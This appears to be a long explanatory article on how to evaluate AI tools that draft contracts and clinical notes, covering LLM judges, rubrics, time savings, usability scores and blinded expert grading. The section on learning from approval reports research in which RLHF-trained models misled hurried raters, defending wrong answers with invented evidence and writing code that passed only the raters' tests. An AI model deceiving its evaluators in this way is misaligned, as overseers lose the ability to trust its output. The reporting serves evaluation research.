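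| Would a court enforce the ban on working for competitors? | Knowledge of the law, and judgement about the employee's role and the market |

A careful layperson can mark the first two items. Anyone can answer the third if a lawyer supplies a table of minimum periods and explains which row applies. The fourth needs a lawyer to mark it.

Experts can also help by choosing the reference material. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 compared pairs of answers to questions that cybersecurity experts had written. It agreed with human experts' preferences in 80% of cases without reference documents and in over 90% with documents that experts had selected.

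A layperson may also mark the easy items less reliably than expected. In Read and colleagues' veterinary examinations, novice raters were less consistent than experienced ones even with a checklist.

### Agreement between judges

Breaking a broad judgement into yes-or-no questions makes judges agree more. CheckEval (Lee et al., 2025) replaces ratings such as "coherence, from 1 to 5" with specific questions derived from aspects of quality that humans defined. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) report in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that CheckEval raised average agreement among 12 model judges by 0.45.

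Jiang and colleagues point out that the figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Some of the increase may come from the answer format alone, because two judges who guess at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. They also cite an audit of 21 model judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance.

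CheckEval is supported by more than agreement between judges, because its scores also correlated strongly with human judgement. When Zhou and Tan reimplemented it and scored 100 summaries, the correlation with expert ratings of fluency was 0.82. Without such a comparison, high agreement may only mean that the judges share a mistake.

In an extreme example from Asgari and colleagues' experiment, all three judges passed just 5.6% of the correct reports when using the list that Opus had made worse over four rounds. Across this and five other versions of the lists, the judges' verdicts matched on at least 98.6% of reports. The team also had a model write test reports to check a generated list. The model wrote them to the same mistaken standard as the list, so the judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests, even though the list still failed 94% of the correct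 reports.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, scores answers with generated checklists. Fixing the checklist before grading raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The researchers left comparison with human experts for later, so it is still unknown whether these much more consistent scores are correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested candidate judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, reports the same limit. Its screening stages "cannot say whether any judge is correct", and the paper calls comparison with a human expert the biggest missing piece.

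### Models and laypeople compared with specialists

Several studies have had both specialists and models judge the same work, so that agreement between models and specialists can be compared with agreement among specialists. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), participants compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and five people judged each pair. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two clinically trained raters assess replies to people seeking emotional support. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models applied expert-written rubrics to answers on 101 professional tasks.

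| Study | Measure | Between specialists | Model with specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.57 | 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 58% | 68% |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Weighted kappa | 0.69 to 0.80 on two qualities | 0.63 to 0.72 on three qualities |
| *PRBench* | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |

On these figures, a good model agrees with a specialist about as well as another specialist does, which is a strong argument for using models to score large numbers of documents. But specialists agree on only 58% of choices between two reports, and coin tosses would agree on 50%, so a model could match them by doing slightly better than chance. The 68% figure also rests on only ten pairs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 54% to 80%.

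Comparing a model with an average of several experts can also make the model look better than it is. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so almost any sensible rater will agree more closely with the average than with one expert. *What Users Cannot See* warns against concluding from such a result that the model outperforms people.

Equal rates of disagreement can also have different causes. If five lawyers grade 100 contracts, some of their individual preferences cancel out, but if one model grades all 100 and consistently favours long clauses, its errors do not cancel out. A developer who picks the tool with the highest score may therefore pick the one that writes the longest clauses.

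In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, the one the experts agreed on least. Of the six qualities, soundness is probably the closest to correctness in a contract or clinical note. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, had an overall correlation of only 0.43 with the experts, so evidence that one model is a reliable judge doesn't show that another is.

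Model judges did much worse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). The researchers had models repeat clinical specialists' blinded comparisons using the same questions and answers. The models' judgments generally matched the specialists' on which tool was best, but they ranked the other tools differently and showed larger differences between tools. Even for a panel of several models, the average correlation was −0.067, essentially no relationship. The models' rankings would have helped a hospital identify the best tool but not choose among the rest.

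Expert-written criteria do not remove all of this disagreement. The judge in *Xpertbench* uses such criteria and is first given an expert's grading of another answer to the same task. Its rate of agreement with experts was 52 percentage points higher than its rate of disagreement. If there were no ties, it agreed with them 76% of the time and disagreed 24%.

Lay raters have a weaker record than models. In *What Users Cannot See*, agreement between pairs of laypeople ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries by experts, crowd workers and two models. On consistency, one of the four qualities rated, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is worse than chance, while Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.65. Both models agreed with the experts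 more than the crowd did on three of the four qualities. On fluency, agreement with the experts was negative for the crowd and both models.

Laypeople's opinions still have value despite these results. Patients are the right people to say whether they can follow a leaflet written for them, though a pharmacist needs to judge whether the dose in it is safe.

### When models learn from people's approval

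Evaluations by non-experts become less trustworthy once developers use non-expert approval to train the model. The standard demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually using a second model that predicts their approval.

The team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used two versions of the reward for question answering, one based on judgements about similar answers and the other on the public's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they based the reward on how their raters worked. Raters in a pilot had typically tried two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests available.

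Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to check each program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two question-answering versions and by 14.3 points for programming, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in question answering with the first version of the reward, and by 18.3 points in programming.

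The trained models had become better at hiding their mistakes. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of it passed every test the raters devised but failed others. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but they received the same reward for a correct answer as for one whose faults a hurried reader would miss.

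The models were small and are now old, and the raters had little time, so the percentages do not predict how a lawyer would do with a current drafting tool. But even with more time, a layperson would still be unable to tell that a clause is unenforceable, and training a tool on that person's approval would not teach it to avoid such clauses.

Since then, developers have increasingly turned to rubrics. Asgari and colleagues call having a model apply a rubric the default way to grade open-ended work, and rubrics also serve as rewards in training. This removes the hurried human from the process but can reproduce the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, for example, scored higher on its rubric but got worse overall. Asgari and colleagues add that if a model revises the rubric used to train its own family, the rubric can come to reflect that family's preferences before training begins.

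### Thirty smart contracts and two matching averages

The comparison with human experts in *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) is much weaker than it looks. The team had GPT-4o-mini turn plain-English descriptions into 9,000 smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a blockchain. The same model then scored the contracts out of 100 on a rubric covering functions, variables, the order of states, business logic and code quality, with business logic counting for 35%.

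Three doctoral students with backgrounds in blockchain systems and formal methods checked the scores by applying the rubric to 30 of the contracts, without seeing the model's scores or one another's. Their mean score was 81.88 and the model's was 81.54. Goel and colleagues conclude that the automated scores match expert judgement to within 0.34 points.

However, the model's mean covers all 9,000 contracts, while the students' covers only 30. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 12.87, so the mean of a random 30 would typically differ from the overall mean by about 2.3 points (12.87/√30). Even if the students had given every contract the same score as the model, the two means would have been within 0.34 points of each other only about one time in nine, so the closeness of the match is largely luck. The match is still evidence that the model's scores were not greatly inflated across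 the board, since the students would then probably have averaged far less than 81.

Nor would equal means on the same contracts show that two scorers agree. Here is an invented example:

| Contract | Model's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 70 |
| 2 | 86 | 78 |
| 3 | 78 | 86 |
| 4 | 70 | 94 |
| Mean | 82 | 82 |

The means are identical, but the scorers disagree about every contract, by an average of 16 points, and rank the contracts in opposite orders. A buyer who accepted contracts scoring at least 80 would take the first two using the model's scores and the last two using the expert's. The scorers' grade distributions are also identical, so the same weakness applies to the further support Goel and colleagues offer, which is that the students' and the model's grade distributions are similar.

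The model had scored every contract, so the team could easily have compared its scores with the students' one contract at a time and reported the typical difference and the correlation. They did compare the model's security findings with those of Slither, a conventional program that looks for known weaknesses in code. When the model flagged a type of vulnerability, Slither found one of the same type 79.4% of the time. This is useful independent evidence about security, but it does not test the overall scores.

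The students also took the rubric as given, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises expert choices that are valid and often better. Contracts written by human experts averaged 73.25 on the same rubric, 8.29 points below the generated ones. Goel and colleagues attribute the gap to the model following each description literally, while experienced developers combine functions and reduce running costs. The students saw only generated contracts, so their scores could not show this penalty. Asking them to compare some generated and expert-written contracts without the rubric would have tested the criteria as well as the judge.

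## Time saved and usability ratings

Studies of drafting tools often report drafting time and user ratings alongside coverage. Both are easy to collect, and neither requires anyone to judge whether the document is correct. But a fast draft only helps if a professional can turn it into a usable document with reasonable effort, so studies should measure the time until the document is ready to sign or file.

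### From first draft to finished document

Suravarjhula and colleagues measured their statement-of-work system's generation time, from when a user submitted the input to when the first output appeared. The five to seven days they give for manual drafting probably include nights and waits for colleagues' answers, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. They also noted that manual drafts needed legal review. Generated drafts presumably need it too, but the generation time does not include it.

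A fairer comparison counts all the work, plus the expected cost of errors that nobody catches:

total cost in time = briefing + generation + checking + correcting + (probability of a missed error × time lost if one is missed)

Suppose a lawyer can write a supply agreement from the firm's template in 90 minutes, and a drafting tool can produce one in a minute. With invented but plausible figures, the accounts might look like this:

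| Minutes per agreement | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions for the tool | 0 | 5 |
| Producing the draft | 70 | 1 |
| Reading and checking | 15 | 50 |
| Correcting | 5 | 34 |
| Working time | 90 | 90 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 96 | 102 |

The tool cuts the time to produce a draft by 99% but saves the lawyer no working time. Checking takes longer because the lawyer did not write the text. For example, the lawyer has to look up where a generated notice period came from, which they would already know if they had just typed it.

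The estimate of time lost to missed errors is based on the assumption that 10% of the tool's drafts contain a serious error and the lawyer catches 80% of these, so 2% of finished agreements still contain one. If each takes ten hours to fix later, the expected loss is 12 minutes per agreement. Lawyers make mistakes too, so the estimate for hand-drafted agreements also includes time lost to errors, assuming that 1% of them contain one.

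If the lawyer halves the checking time to 25 minutes, working time falls to 65 minutes, and a study that measured only working time would report a 28% saving. But if the lawyer then catches only half the errors, 5% of agreements still contain one, and the expected time lost to errors rises to 30 minutes. The total is 95 minutes, one minute less than by hand. If better drafts took 20 minutes to check and five to correct, the lawyer would save almost an hour of work.

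An early study of hospital documents shows how hard it is to interpret time savings without the cost of correction. For Dubinski, Won and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence in neurosurgery*, two trainee neurosurgeons wrote discharge summaries and operation reports for 30 patients, ten for each of three conditions, using speech-recognition software. They then produced the same number of documents with a version of ChatGPT from January 2023. Two senior physicians rated how factually correct the ChatGPT documents were, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. These are the median times and correctness ratings for the operation reports:

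| Operation | Speech recognition | ChatGPT | Correctness of ChatGPT reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining a chronic bleed around the brain | 13.1 min | 2.7 min | 78% |
| Relieving pressure on the spine | 19 min | 3.2 min | 79% |
| Removing a tumour through the skull | 21 min | 5.1 min | 71% |

Discharge summaries were also much quicker to write with ChatGPT, and their correctness ratings were 81% to 85%. The exact times are uncertain because the paper's text gives medians of 2.3 to 4.6 minutes, while its table gives 1.85 minutes for all three conditions.

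Dubinski and colleagues acknowledge that they could not investigate how long senior physicians would need to complete the documents. For tumour operations, ChatGPT saved about 16 minutes per report. If a surgeon needed 16 minutes to find and fix the faults in a report rated 71% correct, the saving would disappear. The percentage also does not distinguish trivial faults from dangerous ones. The senior physicians did not rate the dictated documents, so there is no human figure to compare with the 71%. The software is long out of date, and all the patients had uncomplicated operations, which are probably the easiest to write up.

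### Estimated hours and missed errors

Some published time savings come from people's estimates. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a system that rewrites a global bank's internal procedures in a standard format. The people responsible for ten procedures estimated that rewriting one by hand would take 27.4 hours on average. They estimated that bringing the output of the system's first version up to a publishable standard took 10.6 hours. For the second version, they estimated 2.9 hours, based on seven of the ten procedures.

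Nobody timed this work. The estimates for manual work cluster at 17, 25 and 33 hours, which suggests that people were choosing between rough bands. Ali and colleagues consider such estimates good enough for deciding which projects to pursue, but want timed, matched tasks before anyone claims a financial benefit. They are more confident in the improvement from the first version to the second, which was consistent across documents. They did not grade the content, and they point out that if a regulatory step were dropped from a procedure without anyone noticing, the harm could outweigh the time saved.

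To account for such harm, Ali and colleagues propose measuring the reviewer catch rate, the share of errors that a human reviewer finds. An evaluator plants known errors in some drafts, gives the drafts to reviewers and counts how many of the errors they catch. Ali and colleagues call this rate the least-studied quantity in the field. They conjecture that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of errors in fluent drafts with citations, and that the rate falls as errors become rarer. If they are right, some of the benefit of better drafts is lost because people check them less carefully.

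The formula for the value of a system needs two corrections. It estimates the chance of a harmful error in each task by multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of errors that reviewers miss. This gives a rate per sentence, which has to be multiplied by the number of sentences. In the bank's credit memos, 1.6% of the better model's sentences were unsupported. A 100-sentence document would then contain 1.6 such sentences on average, and a reviewer who catches 70% of them would leave 0.48. The formula as printed gives 0.0048. It also subtracts review time twice, once when calculating the time saved and again as a separate deduction.

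### A trial that measured time and quality together

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, used a design that avoids many of these problems. They randomly assigned doctors in a Japanese hospital's eye department to write documents with or without an AI assistant. Seventeen completed the work, each writing a discharge summary and a referral letter for the same six simulated patients while software recorded the time.

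Eight doctors edited drafts that the assistant had produced from the patient's record. The other nine filled in matching templates themselves. The researchers also kept the unedited AI drafts as a third group. Eye specialists graded every document from 0 to 10 without being told who or what had written it.

| | AI draft edited by a doctor | Doctor alone | Unedited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of discharge summaries | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
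| Quality of referral letters | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Time for discharge summaries, compared with doctor alone | 59.4 seconds less | – | – |
| Time for referral letters, compared with doctor alone | 52.9 seconds more | – | – |

The unedited drafts received the lowest grades in the trial but were by far the fastest to produce, so a study that recorded only generation time would have ranked them first.

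Neither difference in the doctors' time was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 150.6 seconds saved to 31.7 seconds lost for summaries, and from 7.0 seconds saved to 112.9 seconds lost for referrals. If both estimates were accurate, a doctor who wrote both documents would save only about six seconds per patient. Takayama and colleagues suggest that the assistant's rigid templates suited standardised summaries better than referral letters, which vary more and which doctors like to word in their own way.

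The paper also reports a simpler analysis that treats each document as independent, in which both time differences are significant. But only 17 doctors wrote the 102 summaries in the comparison, so the main analysis is more reliable because it accounts for doctors writing more than one summary.

The quality of the edited documents is better evidence for the assistant. Edited referral letters were better than those the doctors wrote themselves, and the difference was statistically significant. Edited summaries were also better, but not significantly so. A hospital could reasonably adopt the assistant for better letters even if it saved no time, and measuring only time would have missed this benefit.

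The quality grades have weaknesses too. One specialist graded each case, so nobody knows whether another would have agreed. The graders were among the paper's authors, and the department had helped develop the assistant. The graders correctly guessed the origin of 76% of the summaries that doctors wrote alone and 60% of the edited ones, so any preference for the assistant could have influenced the grades. Every doctor did the tasks in the same order, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of case difficulty from that of practice or tiredness.

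According to Takayama and colleagues, two earlier studies timed doctors editing AI drafts and found that they saved time, but neither assessed the quality of the edited documents. The doctors may have worked more efficiently or checked the drafts less.

### Feeling faster

People can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. The best-known evidence comes from a programming trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

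Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced their time by 20% overall. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they did so task by task, whereas the 20% was a judgement about the whole experience. The times included work on changes made after another developer had reviewed the code. The projects had strict standards, so the developers could not easily save time by submitting poor work. A trial of contract drafting could likewise time the lawyer until a supervising partner accepts the document.

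The slowdown finding is out of date. A follow-up published in February (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers who used newer AI tools from August 2025 onwards. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no change, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger.

The follow-up had become difficult to run because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them unaided, which removed tasks where AI would probably have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Some participants found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while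 an AI agent was running.

Drafting studies will also face this last problem. A lawyer who answers emails while the tool writes a contract loses little time to generation, but one who sits and waits loses all of it. A study should therefore record the person's working time and the total elapsed time separately.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense, because people may use a fast tool for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

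### The System Usability Scale

Usability ratings are designed to measure opinion. One of the most widely used questionnaires is the System Usability Scale (SUS). In *SUS*, Brooke describes creating it in the 1980s at the computer company Digital Equipment, which needed a quick way to compare people's impressions of different systems or successive versions of one system.

Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements alternate between favourable and unfavourable, starting with a favourable one, so that users have to read each one. Favourable statements score the rating minus 1 and unfavourable statements score 5 minus the rating, so each contributes 0 to 4 points. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

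Suppose a lawyer has just used a drafting tool to produce Draft A, the data-processing contract with the unlawful subcontractor clause, and has not noticed the fault. The completed questionnaire might look like this, with the statements paraphrased from HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025):

| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 5 | 4 |
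| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 5 | 4 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before starting | 1 | 4 |

The points add up to 36, so the score is 36 × 2.5 = 90. This is well above the average of 68 that UXPA's *SUStisfied?* reports. The score is not a percentage correct. A user who answered 3 to every statement would score 50.

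The lawyer could have given the same answers if the clause had been lawful. None of the statements covers whether the document is correct and complete, how long it took to check, or whether the user checked it at all. The ninth comes closest, but the lawyer may feel confident because they missed the fault.

This limit comes from the scale's purpose rather than a flaw in its construction. Brooke designed SUS to give a quick picture of satisfaction, one of three parts of usability in an international standard he helped develop. The other two are effectiveness (whether people achieve their goals) and efficiency (how much effort that takes). SUS scores agree closely with those from longer questionnaires, and Brooke cites research that obtained reliable results from as few as 8 to 12 users.

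Brooke had earlier studied systems that helped doctors make decisions and factory operators diagnose faults. That work mainly measured whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes. Opinions played a minor part because errors could be serious. They mattered more for office software because its reputation affected sales and support costs. Contracts and clinical notes are office documents, but errors in them can be serious, as they could be in the medical and factory systems.

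### How closely satisfaction follows performance

Satisfaction appears to be a weak stand-in for quality, because satisfied users do only slightly better work. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, analyzed the raw data from 73 studies of computer systems. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.164 with effectiveness, which means that differences in satisfaction account for only about 3% of the variation in effectiveness. The correlation was 0.196 between satisfaction and efficiency, and 0.247 between efficiency and effectiveness.

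The link between speed and accuracy depended on the kind of error. Speed had a correlation of 0.441 with avoiding mistakes along the way, such as clicking the wrong button, since these take time to undo, but only 0.155 with avoiding errors in the finished result. A faulty contract clause is an error in the finished result, and it doesn't slow down a user who overlooks it.

Users were also poor judges of their own performance. In six studies that recorded both users' accuracy and their opinions of it, the average correlation between the two was 0.22, which was not significantly different from zero. An earlier experiment by Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) found a negligible correlation between the time people took and the quality of their solutions.

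Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found stronger relationships in data from 90 usability tests, mostly of business products. Much depended on when the testers asked about satisfaction:

| Correlation of satisfaction with | Asked after each task | Asked at the end of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Working quickly | 0.47 | 0.25 |
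| Making few errors | 0.44 | 0.16 |

SUS belongs in the right-hand column because users normally complete it once, after all the tasks. Asking users to rate each document as they finish it would probably produce more informative ratings.

Even the higher correlations may not apply to AI drafting. Typical tasks in the tests analysed by Sauro and Lewis included submitting an expense report and putting paper in a printer, where users can often tell whether they have succeeded. A person reading a fluent contract may not notice that a clause is void, especially without legal training, and their satisfaction rating cannot reflect a failure they did not notice.

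### Three lawyers and a contradiction finder

The same gap appears in a recent legal study that measured both opinions and performance. In *CONTRAVIS*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for contradictions in contracts and shows the conflicting passages side by side. Three lawyers from a Brazilian firm each tried it for about 30 minutes and then answered six questions.

All three agreed or strongly agreed that the interface was easy to learn, the navigation was clear and the evidence was easy to interpret. They also agreed that the tool was useful for real contract review and that its explanations helped them. One agreed that they would use it in their own work, one was neutral, and one disagreed, preferring an AI assistant the firm already used.

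The six questions don't cover whether the tool missed anything, which the lawyers could hardly have known. The researchers tested this separately by planting five contradictions in each of four contracts. The tool found 15 of the 20, while the same language model without the tool's map of related paragraphs found eight. The tool also flagged 13 passages that did not match a planted contradiction, compared with six for the model alone. Some of these may have been real problems in the original contracts, but one lawyer noticed that the tool sometimes mistook an exception to a rule for a contradiction.

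The performance test is more important to a buyer than the questionnaire. It found that the tool is much better than the model alone but missed a quarter of the planted contradictions, which a lawyer who relied on it without reading the contract would also miss. The questionnaire is still useful because it revealed that lawyers may not want a second tool, an obstacle the test could not reveal. Sante and colleagues treat the sessions as early feedback for improving the design and do not claim that three lawyers can establish how usable or effective the tool is.

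### Six bad notes behind an average of 4.3

When users do rate the documents themselves, an average can hide the worst ones. Doss, Aryee and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, recorded a hand surgeon's consultations with 68 new patients and had ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model, write the notes. The surgeon rated each note from 1 to 5 for completeness, consistency and readability, and the average was 4.3:

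| Rating | Number of notes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28 |
| 4 | 34 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

The six notes rated 3 or below had critical inaccuracies. In five, the software inserted stray background words or fragments of conversation into important parts of the note. In the sixth, it repeatedly inserted a phrase that nobody had said.

The average would have been 4.45 without these six notes, so together they lowered it by less than 0.2. A tool that made no critical errors but left one minor fact out of every note would score 4.0 on the same scale, so anyone choosing by the average would prefer the tool with the six critical errors.

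The error rate of 8.8% is more useful to a clinic. Doss and colleagues give the example of a day with 40 new patients, when this rate would produce three or four notes with critical inaccuracies. The rate comes from only 68 notes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 4% to 18%. Newer models may do better, but reports on them should still give the number of critical errors separately and describe those errors.

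The surgeon who had seen the patients rated the notes, which helps with spotting invented details. But a single rater who knows that software wrote the notes may be too generous or too harsh. A note can also omit up to two facts and still score 4 on the scale, whether a missing fact is the patient's hobby or an allergy.

Whether the AI saved time depends on whether generation time is counted. The surgeon took 81.2 seconds on average to write a note and 55.1 seconds to edit the AI's version, a saving of 26 seconds per note, or about 17 minutes over 40 patients. But the software took 48.4 seconds to generate each note. If the surgeon had to wait for it, the total would be 103.5 seconds, longer than writing the note by hand.

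A member of the research team made the recordings, uploaded them and added the patients' age and sex, but nobody timed the uploading or data entry. The surgeon had to say examination findings aloud, which was not the usual practice and could have lengthened the consultation. The surgeon had also written a note for each patient before editing the AI's version later in the day. Having already worked out what to write may have made the editing faster than in normal use.

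### When time and ratings can decide a purchase

Time saved and user satisfaction are much more informative once experts have established that the documents are good enough. If lawyers find that two tools produce equally sound contracts, a buyer can sensibly choose the tool whose contracts take 20 minutes less to check. If doctors find that two tools produce equally safe notes, they will probably keep using the one they prefer.

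Ratings are direct evidence of friction. If the SUS score falls after an update, that is a good reason to watch people use the new version, since the score will not identify the problem. Questions about future use can reveal barriers such as the Brazilian firm's existing assistant. People's actions are even stronger evidence. The developers who turned down paid work rather than give up AI clearly valued it, though their choice does not show how much time it saved.

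When quality differs, a buyer can combine it with time by calculating the cost of each acceptable document:

time per acceptable document = average total time per document / share of documents that experts accept

For example, suppose Tool A takes 60 minutes per contract, including checking and correction, and experts accept 95% of the finished contracts. Tool B takes 50 minutes, and they accept 75%. Tool A then takes about 63 minutes per acceptable contract and Tool B about 67, so Tool A saves time even though it takes longer per contract. This calculation counts only the time wasted on rejected contracts. If some of the faulty contracts would reach clients, the buyer also has to account for the harm they could do, which would probably increase Tool A's advantage.

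## Blinded expert evaluation and what it has found

Only experts can determine what share of documents experts accept. Their verdicts are more trustworthy in a blinded evaluation, where they grade documents without knowing who or what wrote them. Blinded evaluation is the most direct test of whether a drafting tool's work is correct and fit for its purpose, though it also has faults.

### Setting up a fair comparison

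Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a drafting tool writes supply agreements as well as its own lawyers do. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Draw 60 past instructions at random. For each one, get an agreement from the tool and another from a lawyer who has the same instructions and precedents.
2. Put both agreements in the same template and remove names, file properties and stray phrases such as an offer to make further changes.
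3. Show the two agreements in random order, so that a grader who tires or tends to favour the first one does not consistently help one side.
4. Have at least two experts grade each pair without consulting each other.
5. Give the graders the client's instructions and correspondence, and enough time to check the agreements against them.
6. Choose a primary outcome before anyone sees a grade. This is the one measure that will decide the comparison, such as the share of agreements a grader would send out after ten minutes of editing.
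7. Report how often the graders agreed, and how often they could guess which agreement came from the tool.

Matching the documents case by case matters because some cases are much harder than others, as Kernberg and colleagues found with consultations. Without matching, a tool that happened to be given the easy cases would look better than a doctor who was given the hard ones.

It is difficult to hide who wrote a document from graders when the clues to authorship are also part of its quality. For *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models* (2024), Tung, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 and junior doctors write the same letters. The doctors made an average of 1.7 grammatical errors per letter and GPT-4 made none. Correcting the errors would hide a real difference between the letters, but leaving them in gives graders a clue. It therefore helps to ask graders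 to guess who wrote each document, since about half their guesses will be right if they cannot tell. In the Japanese trial of an AI assistant for eye doctors, graders guessed correctly more often than that, so the blinding only partly worked.

Organisers can also mix AI-written documents into the work that experts already have to mark. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) did this with essays by eight models and 42 students on a Thai bar exam. The models averaged 13.12 marks out of 30 and the students 12.04, both below the conventional pass mark of 15. The hardest question for the models was about the difference between how partners run a business among themselves and what they owe to outsiders. A law firm could similarly add generated drafts to the work that partners review every week.

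### What a label does to a grade

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, measured how much a grade changes when only the supposed author does. They wrote two one-page acknowledgements of debt, in which a tenant admits owing rent. One was about 200 words long and the other about 250. Both met the requirements of Czech law, and no AI tool had any part in them. The researchers labelled one document "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted", and swapped the labels for about half the participants. Forty-two law students and 33 lawyers then rated both documents from 1 to 5:

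| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Correctness of the shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Language of the longer document | 4.64 | 3.85 |
| Language of the shorter document | 4.44 | 4.11 |

The AI label lowered each document's ratings by 0.3 to 0.8 points, although the text was the same. The label affected correctness ratings slightly more (0.48 points on average) than the choice of document did (0.43). Thirty-five participants rated the "human" document as more correct, seven rated the "AI" document as more correct, and the other 33 saw no difference. The label appeared to sway students more than lawyers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

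The participants' comments suggest that the label affected some judgements more than others. Nobody complained that a document failed to meet the legal requirements, whichever label it carried. Documents labelled as AI drew more criticism on matters of taste, such as wording. One participant called a paragraph "artificial" while noting that it contained the same information as the human version. A yes-or-no item such as "Does the document state the amount owed?" is therefore probably less vulnerable to this bias than a general grade, which favours checklists.

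The effect may be smaller in ordinary grading, because the labels were in coloured type at the top and bottom of the page and each participant saw both labels, which invited a comparison. Bias can also raise scores, as when developers grade their own product. An evaluator cannot correct an unblinded score by adding half a point, because the size and even the direction of the bias will be unknown.

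### Equal totals and unequal trust

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is a large blinded comparison of real clinical documents from a Dutch university hospital. It used the summaries doctors had written for 292 patients who left the hospital during one week in April 2025. A tool in the hospital's record system, running GPT-4o, wrote a second summary for each patient from the clinical notes, and nobody edited it. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair in random order without knowing which was which. They also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care.

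| | AI summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Both reviewers trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One reviewer trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither reviewer trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

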